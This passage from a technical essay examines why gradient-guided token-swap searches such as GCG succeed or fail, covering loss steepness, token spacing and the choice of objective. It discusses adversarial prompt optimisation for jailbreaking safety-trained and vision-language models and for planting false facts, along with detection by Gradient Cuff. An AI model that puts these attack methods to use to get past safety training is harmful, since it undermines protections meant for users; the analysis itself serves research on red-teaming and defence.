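The ripple can do this because its slope reaches its height times its frequency, $0.2\times40=8$, which outweighs the trend's slope of $-2$. The combined slope has the wrong sign at about 42% of all points. The gradient is still accurate close to the current token. For a move of 0.01, the predicted rise is 0.060 and the true rise is 0.058. But the loss is back to 5 by $x=0.062$ and stays below 5 for every larger $x$.

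Averaging the loss over random displacements of $x$ nearly removes the ripple if the displacements are large enough. Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ multiplies the ripple by $e^{-(40\sigma)^2/2}$. For $\sigma=0.1$ this factor is about 0.0003, and the slope at $x=0$ becomes $-1.997$, but for $\sigma=0.01$ the slope is still $+5.4$. In practice, averaging takes many gradient computations, because one has to estimate the average from gradients at random points. With $\sigma=0.1$ these gradients scatter around $-2$ with a standard deviation of about 5.7, so it takes about 130 of them to bring the standard error down to 0.5.

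The sine has derivatives of every order, so infinite differentiability doesn't protect a search from this kind of error. But the example isn't evidence that real losses have ripples. A real loss depends on hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, and broad curvature alone could make its gradient misleading. For example, the loss $5-2x+4x^2$ has slope $-2$ at $x=0$, so the predicted loss at $x=1$ is 3. The true loss is 7, because the swap jumps past the minimum at $x=0.25$. Averaging over noise doesn't help here, because it raises the whole curve by $4\sigma^2$ and leaves every slope unchanged. Noise is therefore a remedy for ripples but not for broad curvature, and which of the two a real loss has is an empirical question.

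### How much analyticity helps

One argument for this view is that the loss of a transformer with smooth components is analytic in the embeddings, so it equals its Taylor series around every prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove this for the embeddings and weights jointly in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). They use it to show that, with probability one over the random initial weights, two different prompts never give exactly the same final vector, even after training.

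Analyticity gives little reason to trust the gradient. The toy loss is analytic too, and its Taylor series at $x=0$ converges to the right value everywhere, but the gradient gives only the first-order term. At $x=1$ the later terms grow to about $3\times10^{15}$ before they cancel, and the sum doesn't settle until past degree 100. The derivatives at the current token together determine the loss at the candidate, but a search couldn't use them in that form.

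The theorem also covers fewer models than it appears to. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 models and found analytic activation functions in all of them. But at least seven, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models, and the transformer in the proof has no experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward step contains many alternative networks, called experts, and a router scores them for each token. *ReMoE* (2024) describes the usual rule, which keeps the $k$ highest scores and replaces the others with zero. This creates a jump at the $k$-th largest score. Suppose $k=1$ and two experts have scores of 0.501 and 0.499. A tiny change in the embedding can reverse their order, and the output jumps from about half of what the first expert computes to about half of what the second computes.

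At such a boundary the loss is discontinuous, and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump because it is computed with the set of active experts held fixed. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) warns that nearly identical inputs can go to substantially different sets of experts. How much this matters to a search is less clear. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022), trained routers were often stable in experiments, and changes in routing reduced accuracy only slightly. However, accuracy is a coarse measure, and a jump in loss too small to change an answer could still change the ranking of candidates by loss.

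### What soft prompts show

People routinely train soft prompts by gradient descent, which they could not do if the loss were erratic at every scale.

In *GPT Understands, Too*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration that soft prompts, trained with a method called P-tuning, can outperform prompts made of tokens. On questions such as which country a place is in, BERT-base, a small model, ranked the right answer first 31.1% of the time with handwritten prompts, 43.3% with prompts from AutoPrompt's token search and 48.3% with P-tuning. P-tuning may have scored higher because its search space is easier to search, but also because that space contains better prompts, since continuous vectors can take values that no token has. The comparison does not separate these two effects.

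Liu and colleagues themselves listed the spacing of tokens, which they called "discreteness", as one of two difficulties in training continuous prompts. They argued that pretraining leaves the word embeddings highly discrete, and that because stochastic gradient descent moves parameters only within a small neighbourhood, a randomly initialised prompt would easily get stuck in a local minimum. They didn't measure this. To address it, they generated the vectors with a small auxiliary network instead of optimising them directly.

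Later work suggests that the difficulty isn't general. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a system prompt to tell Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. To find a prompt that made those numbers as probable as possible, they trained soft prompts of 128 vectors directly, from random starting values. They then asked the model to put each soft prompt into words, rather than rounding it to tokens, and used the true loss to choose among the resulting sentences.

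| Prompt | Loss on held-out numbers | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.523 | – |
| Token-swap search (GCG) | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| Relaxation by projection towards tokens | 0.461 | 0 of 20 |
| Relaxation by a distribution over tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| Soft prompt put into words | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| Original prompt | 0.410 | – |

The verbalised soft prompts closed about three quarters of the gap between the empty prompt and the original one, while token-swap search closed just under half. The soft prompts must have captured the animal, since the numbers contain no mention of it. So gradient descent found something meaningful on a loss where token swaps made less progress. But part of the advantage probably comes from the model's fluent wording, which limits the final choice to sensible sentences.

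These successes are evidence against the rippled toy loss as a model of real losses. On the toy loss, gradient descent in short steps from $x=0$ would move left and stop at $x=-0.033$, in a dip with a loss of 4.87. If real losses had such dips in every direction, soft prompts would hardly train, unless the noise and step size of practical optimisers carried them across. The bowl fits the evidence better because gradient descent easily reaches its bottom, while a token swap still overshoots it.

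But soft prompts can succeed even if each gradient is accurate only over a very short distance, because the optimiser computes a new gradient after every step. It can descend even a very steep loss if its steps are short enough. The success of soft prompts therefore rules out a loss that is chaotic at every scale, but the loss could still be much too steep or too curved for a gradient to predict the effect of swapping one token for another.

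### A search that works despite the spacing

A gradient can sometimes guide a search over tokens even when they lie far apart. Nikolaou and colleagues built a method, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the model's internal vectors at one layer. It works from left to right, searching at each position for the token that reproduces the observed vector. The gradient of the distance to that vector determines which tokens it tries first.

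It recovered every token after trying an average of about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or about 70 of 32,000 tokens in Mistral-7B and 280 of 128,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2 it took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. Recovering longer prompts from the last layer took only slightly longer than recovering them from the first, so passing through many layers doesn't seem to spoil the gradient.

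The embeddings are exactly as far apart in this task as in any other search on the same model, so spacing alone can't explain why other searches fail. But this task is easier, because an exact solution always exists and the earlier tokens are already known. The method also updates a continuous vector as it goes, rather than relying on one gradient at one token. An adapted version of PEZ minimised the same distance and recovered nothing, so the measure of distance isn't sufficient by itself.

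### Steepness and spacing as one quantity

"The network is too steep" and "the tokens are too far apart" can describe the same model in different units, because only the product of steepness and spacing affects a token swap. Rescaling the embeddings to spread the tokens out makes the loss less steep and leaves both terms of the Taylor expansion unchanged.

A real difference remains in how the loss behaves on the way from one token to another. Let

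$$\varphi(t) = \mathcal{L}(E_a + t\Delta), \qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

be the loss at a fraction $t$ of the way, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. Rescaling the embeddings doesn't change this curve. The question is how far along it the prediction $\varphi(0)+t\,\varphi'(0)$ holds. If the prediction already fails at a thousandth of the way, the loss is too irregular even for small moves, and closer tokens would hardly help. If it holds for a tenth or a third of the way and fails before the end, the distance of the swap is a fair explanation. If it holds all the way, neither view is right and the fault must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the objective. In the toy loss, the error passes a tenth of the predicted change at $t=0.017$, which is close to the first case.

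The curvature at the current token can't replace this measurement. At $x=0$ the second derivative of the toy loss is $-320\sin 0=0$, so the ratio of curvature to gradient that Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed is also zero. That would suggest that the gradient is reliable at any distance. One has to run the model at points along the line, and for ordinary candidate tokens, not only in the direction of the gradient.

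The loss between two tokens may follow a smooth curve that isn't straight. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* that a vector between two token embeddings can act on a model as something distinct from either token. In a related experiment, they gradually reduced the weight that attention gives to four repetitions of "apple" in a counting question. Llama 3's most probable answer moved continuously from 4 through 3 and 2 to 1. For the target "3", the loss along this path first falls and then rises again, so its slope at the start gives a misleading estimate of its value at the end. Because this experiment changed the tokens' weights and not their embeddings, it doesn't establish how far a gradient stays accurate between two tokens.

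## The view that the objective is badly chosen

A search can also fail because it minimises the wrong quantity. The target loss measures the probability of one exact string, but people who run a search usually want a certain kind of answer, whatever its wording.

People who blame the objective may mean that it is misaligned, so that a prompt with a lower loss isn't necessarily a better prompt. They may also mean that it is rugged, with more flat areas and local minima than another loss would have on the same model. Of the two, only ruggedness could explain why the gradient mispredicts how a token swap will change the loss, because a gradient can accurately predict changes in a misaligned loss.

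### What one exact string leaves out

The target loss scores each target token as if the model had already written all the earlier ones correctly. This is called teacher forcing, a term from language model training. The loss takes little compute, because one pass through the model gives every term, and it is differentiable, because computing it doesn't involve choosing output tokens. But the loss is a sum over tokens, so one very improbable token can account for most of it.

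This example uses the gardening question again, with the target "Use a fork" and one token per word. The table gives invented probabilities for three versions of the prompt.

| Prompt | "Use" | "a" after "Use" | "fork" after "Use a" | Target loss | Any answer that recommends a fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 6.37 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.81 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

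With prompt A, the model nearly always answers "With a fork", which is just as good as the target. The loss doesn't account for this, so A has the highest loss, 98% of which comes from the word "Use". Prompt B has less than half of A's loss, although the model then almost always recommends something else. Prompt C has the lowest loss, but if the model gives "Water" a probability of 0.55 as the first word, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, will never produce the target.

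Greedy decoding is certain to produce the target only when the total loss is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Below that threshold, the whole string has a probability above one half, and so does each token in it. The average loss per token can look small even when the total is far above the threshold. For a target of 20 tokens, an average loss of 0.1 gives a total of 2 and a string probability of only about 0.14.

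Because of the logarithm, the change in the loss also depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Raising the probability of "Use" from 0.002 to 0.004 lowers the loss by 0.69, as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.90, but the first increase changes about one answer in 500 and the second changes nearly half. Because of teacher forcing, a search can also lower the loss substantially by improving continuations that the model would rarely reach. If "Use" has a probability of 0.002, raising the probability of "fork" after it from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 2.2 but affects at most 0.2% of the answers.

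The same sensitivity is the main argument for the loss. *PMPO* (2025), a method for improving prompts on ordinary tasks, uses cross-entropy to score prompts because, unlike accuracy, it is continuous and reflects changes in the model's confidence. A search that counted only correct answers would get no signal until an answer changed. Where people have marked one answer as better than another, *PMPO* adds a loss on the difference between the model's scores for the two:

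$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s^+-s^-)\big).$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the better and the worse answer, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. A prompt that raises both scores equally does not lower the loss. But the loss still compares fixed strings, so "With a fork" gets no credit unless someone has listed it as an answer.

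### Reaching the bottom of the wrong loss

The clearest evidence of misalignment comes from a task in which the search worked well. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three models passages that contradict what the models know, such as the claim that the BBC develops macOS. They used GCG to find 20 tokens that make the model answer from the passage when placed after it. The target was the passage's answer followed by a full stop and the end-of-turn marker, which is very nearly the behaviour they wanted. On questions from one dataset where the model had rejected the passage, the searched tokens changed 98% to 100% of the answers, compared with 6% to 29% for 20 random tokens.

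Ho and colleagues repeated the question in the next turn of the conversation. On Llama-3.1-8B, only 17% of the changed answers persisted, and the model would correct itself unprompted. For some of the failed cases, they reran the search for 150 steps with the repeated question added to the loss, and compared this with 150 steps on the original question alone.

| Model | Cases | Survived, original question only | Survived, repeated question added |
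|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 15% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 53% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 | 40% | 96% |

The model, the tokens, the search method and the number of steps were the same, so the difference must come from the objective. These are single runs on few cases, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on Llama.

They found something similar with questions that follow from the planted fact, such as which country the developer of macOS is based in. On Llama and Mistral, the searches on the original question ended with an average loss of 0.002, which means the models gave the target a probability close to 1. Yet Llama's answers matched the planted fact on only 16% of the follow-up questions, and Mistral's on 41%. Adding other follow-up questions to the loss raised these figures to 68% and 67%. Gemma reached 77% without them, so how far a fixed target generalises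 also depends on the model.

These searches almost minimized their loss, so neither steepness nor the spacing of the tokens can explain why they failed. The better objectives were also sums of teacher-forced cross-entropies, but over more questions. Their success is a reason to choose the targets more carefully, but it doesn't show whether cross-entropy makes the loss landscape rugged.

### A smoother loss on images

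Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, plotted the loss landscapes of cross-entropy and a loss on meaning that they designed. They were searching for images that change the answers of a vision-language model, which takes an image together with text. At each position, their loss averages the embeddings of all the tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, and measures the angle between this average and an embedding of the target. Predicting a word whose embedding is close to the target word's therefore earns partial credit. The target embedding also mixes in later words of the target, with weights that adapt to the model's predictions.

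Over a grid of images along two random directions, the cross-entropy loss had large flat areas and many local minima, while the loss on meaning was smooth and led towards a single region of low loss.

The plots are weaker evidence than they look. Each is a two-dimensional slice through a space of about 150,000 dimensions. Pixels vary continuously, so the plots leave out the jumps between tokens that make text hard to search. Cui and colleagues started each early-stage plot from an image optimised in that plot's own setting, so the slices pass through different parts of the space. They also attribute part of the roughness to the constraints they placed on the images. How rough a surface looks also depends on the range of the loss, and cross-entropy can grow without limit, while a loss based on an angle has a fixed range.

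From the formulas alone, we would expect the opposite pattern. When the target is improbable, cross-entropy has a slope of about 1 or more with respect to the logits, so it can be flat only where changing the image hardly changes the target's logit relative to the others. The average embedding barely responds to the logits when the model gives some other word a probability near 1, so a loss based on it should be flatter than cross-entropy. The flat areas in the cross-entropy plot must therefore come from how the network responds to those images, not from the logarithm.

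The smoothing seems to have come from comparing each position with later target words as well as its own, not from the partial credit for similar words. When each position was compared only with its own target word, the surface was about as spiky as with cross-entropy. Giving later words some weight made it smoother, but too much weight led the search towards irrelevant outputs. In one case the model's most probable first token became a comma, which occurs later in the target but is useless as an answer. So changing a loss to make it easier to minimise can also make it a worse measure of what the searcher wants.

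The measured results are more informative than the plots. With the rest of the method unchanged, replacing cross-entropy with the new loss raised the success rate on the searched model from 72% to 82%, and the average on four other models from 56% to 72%. Without the adaptive weights, the loss on meaning reached 68% and 58%, roughly the same as cross-entropy, so whether such a loss helps depends a lot on how it's built.

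### Scoring sampled answers

A more direct remedy is to score what the model actually writes instead of the probability of a fixed target string. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues proposed this for testing safety-trained models in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). They call the fixed-string objective inconsistent because improving it doesn't necessarily improve the result. In one of their examples, the model gave the target opening a probability above 60% but then continued in a way that defeated the purpose of the search.

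Let $R(y)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of an answer $y$, assigned by a second model acting as a judge. The new objective is the expected quality of the model's answers to prompt $x$:

$$J(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,R(y).$$

If $R$ is 1 for every answer that recommends a fork and 0 for the rest, the invented prompts A, B and C score 0.90, 0.06 and 0.43, which is the ranking a gardener would want. The gradient has a convenient form, known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE:

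$$\nabla J(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\big].$$

Each sampled answer is thus a target for ordinary cross-entropy, weighted by its quality. The fixed-string objective is the special case in which the sample is always the same string and its weight is always 1.

The search can't average over all possible answers, so it estimates the gradient from a few samples, and the estimate is noisy. A standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract the average score of the other samples from each answer's score. Two answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 then get weights of 0.2 and −0.2, and the search makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but if all the samples are equally bad, every weight is zero. If 1% of the possible answers are good and the search samples four, there is a 96% chance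 that none of the four will be good.

Geisler and colleagues therefore combined a few of the model's own answers with chosen ones, including the old fixed target. This biases the estimate and keeps part of the old objective. Adding only one random answer to the fixed target brought no improvement. Each step of token-swap search also took about 2 to 11 times as long as before, mostly because the program had to score every candidate prompt on longer answers.

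In return, the success rate of token-swap search rose on all five models tested, including from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B. The success rate of relaxed search rose by 5 to 30 percentage points. The token-swap searches used the same judge during the search and in the final evaluation, so part of their gain could come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. The relaxed searches were evaluated with a different judge and still improved.

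On Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues changed the objective separately for proposing swaps and for choosing among them. Proposing swaps at random and using the new objective to choose among them beat the standard search by a large margin. Proposing swaps with the old objective's gradient was also good enough, provided the new objective was used to choose. Choosing among candidates involves no linear prediction, so this part of the gain can't come from a more accurate gradient and must come from the better objective. Swaps proposed by a gradient still did better than random ones, so the gradient carried some information.

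### The gradient without a target string

If the gradient were unreliable only because the objective specifies an exact string, it should become reliable when the objective doesn't specify one. Feature visualisation tests this, because its objective is an activation inside the network. This objective doesn't involve teacher forcing or the logarithm of a probability, and it has no target text whose alternative wordings could be left out of the score.

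*ADAPT* searched for prompts that activate chosen features in Gemma 2 2B, and the gradient was still a noisy guide. For 50 features, it sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the one-hot gradient ranked best and recorded which ones raised the activation. The improving swaps were spread almost evenly over those ranks, although the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When it sampled from the whole vocabulary, more of the improving swaps had good ranks. The ranking is therefore informative, but it distinguishes poorly among the best-ranked tokens. Runs from the same starting prompt also reached very different activations, with a median spread of 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text.

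The test is imperfect because some features respond to just one word, and a search for such a feature gets little guidance until it tries that word. The gradient was a much better guide in prompt recovery, where Nikolaou and colleagues minimised the distance to a known internal vector. That task was also easier in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a gradient's usefulness depends partly on how much information the objective provides about prompts that are still far from the solution.

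How a search moves matters even when the objective is fixed. In the number-sequence experiment of Hu and colleagues, soft prompts put into words did better than token-swap search. Both methods used the same cross-entropy objective, so a badly chosen objective can't explain the difference.

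## How much the output changes within the distance between two tokens

The gradient is a noisy guide even without a target text, so part of the noise must come from how the model's output varies between one token's embedding and another's. The first two views differ on how far the gradient's prediction should hold as the embedding moves towards another token's.

### The line-segment test

A simple experiment would measure how far the gradient stays accurate. It would start by computing the target loss and its gradient at one position in a prompt. The candidate replacements would include the nearest token, a few tokens that the one-hot gradient ranks highly and a few random ones. For each candidate, one would run the model at many points on the straight line from the current embedding to the candidate's, and compare the loss $\varphi(t)$ with the linear prediction. If the error first exceeds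 some tolerance at a fraction $t^*$ of the way, the gradient is accurate to within that tolerance for a distance of $t^*\|\Delta\|$ in that direction, where $\|\Delta\|$ is the length of the line. One can then compare this distance with the distance to the nearest other token.

Testing a hundred points on the way to each of 20 candidates, at each of ten positions, takes 20,000 runs of the model, only about as many as 40 steps of GCG. The points should be closer together near $t=0$, because 50 evenly spaced points would miss the short stretch where the gradient of the rippled toy loss is accurate.

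Nobody seems to have published a systematic measurement of this kind for the target loss of a 2026 model, although an appendix somewhere could easily contain one. Marro and colleagues examine the relevant line, between the input embeddings of two tokens, but they study how models interpret the vectors along it, not how far a gradient predicts the loss. Other experiments come close to this measurement in other ways.

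### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. The residual stream is the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. They recorded this vector after the first layer, at the last position of two prompts, and moved it in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's. At 50 points along the line, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final output vector had moved.

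One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The two ends of the line therefore correspond to real prompts that differ only in the last token. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. When the two endings were similar, as in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions, and other researchers call them activation plateaus.

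They also tracked the logits of the two prompts' most probable next tokens ("quiet" after "very", "a" after "in"). The difference between these logits followed much the same curve as the output distance, so a cross-entropy loss with one of these tokens as its target would probably have a plateau and a jump too.

To see how general the jumps were, Janiak and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books through Qwen2 and OLMo models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models and after more training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight curves, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce the jumps. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

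This differs somewhat from the line-segment test. The straight line is in the first layer's output, so it corresponds to a curved path among the embeddings, or to no path at all. For the unrelated passages, only the vector at the last position moved, so the far end of the line didn't match a run of the second passage. Distance also has no sign, so it can't show whether the loss on a given target rose or fell. A distance that grows steadily is consistent with a good linear prediction but doesn't prove it.

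The curves do provide evidence against a loss that ripples everywhere. Between dissimilar prompts, the output usually crossed a single boundary, although hundreds or thousands of gates (units that control what passes through a feed-forward step) changed sign on the way. Fifty points along the line would reveal any sizeable ripple longer than about a twentieth of the line. Longer paths can cross more than one boundary. On 200 counting questions like the one about apples, Marro and colleagues found on average 190% more distinct answers than the one a purely discrete model would give.

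### Why a plateau misleads the gradient

The slope on a plateau is almost zero, as on the flat parts of the two-key attention example. Suppose the loss on the way to a good candidate is

$$\varphi(t) = 6-\frac{5}{1+e^{-20(t-0.5)}}.$$

The loss starts just below 6, stays there for about a third of the way, drops steeply around the middle and ends near 1. The slope at $t=0$ is about −0.0045, so the gradient predicts that the swap will lower the loss by 0.0045, but the actual decrease is 5. For a second candidate whose loss falls in a straight line by 0.05, the gradient's prediction is exact. This predicted decrease is eleven times larger than the first candidate's, so the second candidate ranks higher, although it lowers the loss by only a hundredth as much. If the search instead starts from a vector halfway along the first line, the slope is −25 and the gradient overshoots, predicting a loss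 of −9 at the candidate.

The plateau also shows that the result of the line-segment test depends on the tolerance. If the error may not exceed a tenth of the predicted change, the prediction fails after 0.9% of the way, because the predicted change is very small. If the error may not exceed a tenth of the total change between the two tokens, the prediction holds for 39% of the way. For the rippled toy loss, the prediction fails after 1.7% and 4.7% respectively, so the second criterion separates the two cases much better. By that criterion, a plateau is closer to the view that the tokens are too far apart, since the gradient correctly describes a flat neighbourhood and the candidate lies beyond it. But the jump here is five times as steep as the average over the line, and the gradient at the flat start does not show this.

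Averaging the gradient over random noise with a standard deviation along this line of 0.2 times the distance between the two tokens gives a slope of about −0.68 at the start, or 150 times the original. But the noise spreads equally in every other direction. In the 768 dimensions of a small GPT-2, its total length is about 5.5 times the distance between the tokens, so the model would no longer be responding to anything like the original prompt.

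### Random directions are calmer than chosen ones

How much a model's output changes depends heavily on the direction of the perturbation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the residual stream vector at the last position of short prompts, usually at layer 2, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect, as on the plateaus Janiak and colleagues described. A model's predictions were up to about 70 times as sensitive to rotations in the most responsive directions as in the least responsive ones.

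Random directions were among those that affected the output less. In Gemma-2-9B, rotating the vector towards a direction associated with gender or wealth had a larger effect than rotating it towards a random direction, at every angle. The gender direction is the average difference between pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". A token swap produces a similar difference, although a single swap also includes much that the averaging removes. So noise experiments probably understate how strongly a model reacts to swaps that change the meaning.

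Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found that mixing two of these directions weakened their effect. They modelled the response as depending on the sum of the components' sizes, each raised to a power $p$. If all directions are equally sensitive, $p=2$ means that only the length of the change matters. For gender and wealth they fitted $p=2.40$. With that value, an equal mixture of $N$ equally sensitive directions has to be $N^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a change along one of them to have the same effect. That is 6% larger for two directions. It would be 78% larger for 1,000 if the rule held that far, but they tested only pairs.

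A second reason the output changes little is that the later layers are sensitive mainly to a few directions in the residual stream. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) estimates the equivalent of 23 to 47 such directions, depending on the model, which is 0.7% to 1.2% of the residual stream's dimensions. A random vector has only about a tenth of its length in a subspace of that size. The sensitive directions also change with the context, so a search can't find them once and reuse them for every prompt.

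### Small changes to the embeddings

Two studies perturbed the input embeddings themselves. To relate their perturbations to a token swap, we need the distance between tokens, and since the studies give their perturbations in other units, this has to be a rough estimate. If the entries of the embeddings vary independently with a standard deviation of $s$, two unrelated tokens are typically $s\sqrt{2d}$ apart, where $d$ is the number of entries. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$. The noise therefore covers a fraction

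$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt d}{s\sqrt{2d}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2\,s}$$

of the distance, whatever the dimension. With $s=0.02$, a common setting for embeddings before training, and $d=4096$, unrelated tokens would be about 1.8 apart. Trained embeddings can have a quite different spread, and the nearest token is closer than a typical one, so these figures are no substitute for a measurement.

In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), Wen, Wang and colleagues added noise with $\sigma=0.001$ to every embedding in a question and the model's written reasoning. On the estimate above, that moves each embedding by about 3.5% of the distance to an unrelated token. They drew the noise 20 times and recorded how much the log-probability of each token in the reasoning varied. In the main experiments, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the log-probabilities of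 most tokens hardly changed, but a few were sensitive to the noise.

In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, Llama has to track which positions football players hold after a series of swaps. One draw of the noise lowered the probability of "At" at the start of a sentence from 0.252 to 0.248, which raised its loss by 0.016. Where the model wrongly wrote "left" midfielder instead of "right", the probability of "left" fell from 0.773 to 0.696, raising its loss by 0.10, and the probability of "right" rose from 0.222 to 0.295, lowering its loss by 0.28. The sensitive tokens were often where the reasoning went wrong. The 10% of sentences with the highest noise scores included the first wrong step in 28% to 40% of flawed answers, compared with 15% to 27% when sentences were ranked by their least probable token.

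So steepness varies between output tokens, even within a single answer. One or two sensitive tokens in a target can supply most of the loss's gradient. The loss may then look flat or steep around the prompt's embeddings, depending on whether the target contains a word that was only one of several likely continuations.

These results don't show that the loss changes slowly in every direction. For small noise, the standard deviation of the log-probability is $\sigma$ times the length of the gradient. A 500-token text with 4,096 numbers per embedding has about two million numbers, so the noise has a length of about $1{,}400\,\sigma$. If the linear prediction held, moving the same distance along the gradient would change the log-probability about 1,400 times as much as a typical draw of noise. Their derivation assumes that it holds at $\sigma=0.001$. An easy test would be to double $\sigma$ and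 check that the standard deviation doubles.

In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used gradients to choose the direction of the change, rather than choosing it at random. They had each model give its answer before its reasoning. They then took five gradient steps on the question's embeddings, aiming to change the reasoning but keep the answer, and limited the change in each embedding entry to $\epsilon$. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers for which both the answer and the reasoning survived.

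| Model | One-step arithmetic, $\epsilon=0.02$ | Multi-step arithmetic, $\epsilon=0.005$ | Common sense, $\epsilon=0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.9 | 41.8 | 21.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.3 | 63.6 | 79.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 70.6 | 54.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.9 | 46.8 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 20.6 | 59.3 | 10.0 |

The effect was often large. On the common-sense questions, Llama kept the right answer but gave faulty reasoning in 29.7% of cases, according to a judging model that agreed with people about 80% of the time. The answer itself changed more often, even though the objective penalised this. On one-step arithmetic, Qwen lost 97.6% of its correct answers. The models are harder to compare, because a given $\epsilon$ may be a larger share of the distance between tokens in one model than in another.

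Jiang and colleagues say that the changes are too small to alter which token each embedding maps to. This sounds like proof that the output changes greatly well within the distance between two tokens, but the geometry is less favourable. If an embedding moves a distance $r$, the original token stays closer than another token at distance $D$ as long as

$$2r\cos\theta < D,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the move and the direction of the other token. At a cosine of 0.15, about the best that 50,000 random directions reach in 768 dimensions, an embedding could move more than three times the distance between tokens and still have the same nearest token.

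The size of the changes is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues describe $\epsilon$ as a percentage of the original embedding space, but their pseudocode adds it directly to the embedding entries. If it is a percentage of each embedding's size, $\epsilon=0.02$ is at most about 1.4% of the distance between unrelated tokens, and the models' output would be changing very steeply in the worst direction. If it is an absolute amount and $s$ is 0.02, the change is up to 71% of that distance. That is nearly as large as swapping the token at every position of the question, so it would be surprising if the output stayed the same. A run with random changes of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from the choice of direction.

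### Around prompts that a search has found

Steepness also depends on the prompt. The prompts in these experiments were ordinary questions and sentences, but a search soon moves away from such text. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) compares how the model Vicuna-7B behaves near 100 ordinary user queries and near 100 adversarial prompts produced by GCG. Its plots show how often the model answers without refusing as the prompt's embeddings are shifted in two random directions, which are the same for every token. The rate stays close to 1 around ordinary queries, but around adversarial prompts it peaks at the original prompt and falls quickly on all sides. A detector called Gradient Cuff uses this difference to recognise adversarial prompts.

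The flat surface is weak evidence that the loss is flat. The rate comes from sampled answers that a keyword filter sorts into refusals and non-refusals, and it can't rise above 1. As long as the model never comes close to refusing, the probability of a particular wording could change a lot without changing the rate. Each surface is also an average over 100 prompts. If every adversarial prompt had a sudden drop at a slightly different distance, the average would still decline smoothly, so the plots can't distinguish a gradual decline from a flat stretch that ends abruptly.

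The peak is more informative, because moving in random directions was enough to undo what the search had achieved. This is partly to be expected of any optimised prompt, since a search stops where most changes make things worse. But it means we can't assume that the output is as stable under noise where a search ends as it is around ordinary text. A line-segment test would have to start from prompts at several stages of a search, because the gradient may be nearly zero at the beginning and reliable only over a very short distance at the end.

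## Whether the gradient picks better tokens than chance

If the gradient is accurate only over a short distance, it should be a poor guide to replacing whole tokens. GCG still uses it to propose token swaps, and often finds prompts with a very low target loss. This is weak evidence that the gradient picks good swaps, because GCG also runs the model on hundreds of them at each step and keeps the one with the lowest true loss. To measure what the gradient contributes, researchers have to compare its ranking of swaps with their ranking by true loss, or run the same search with swaps proposed in another way.

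### From HotFlip to GCG

The linear score comes from HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2018). *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses a simple form of HotFlip to rewrite a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from it. The program computes the predicted change in loss, $(E_b-E_a)\cdot g_i$, for every token at every position, makes the swap with the best prediction, and repeats. It doesn't check the prediction against the true loss, so if the gradient is misleading, it makes a bad swap.

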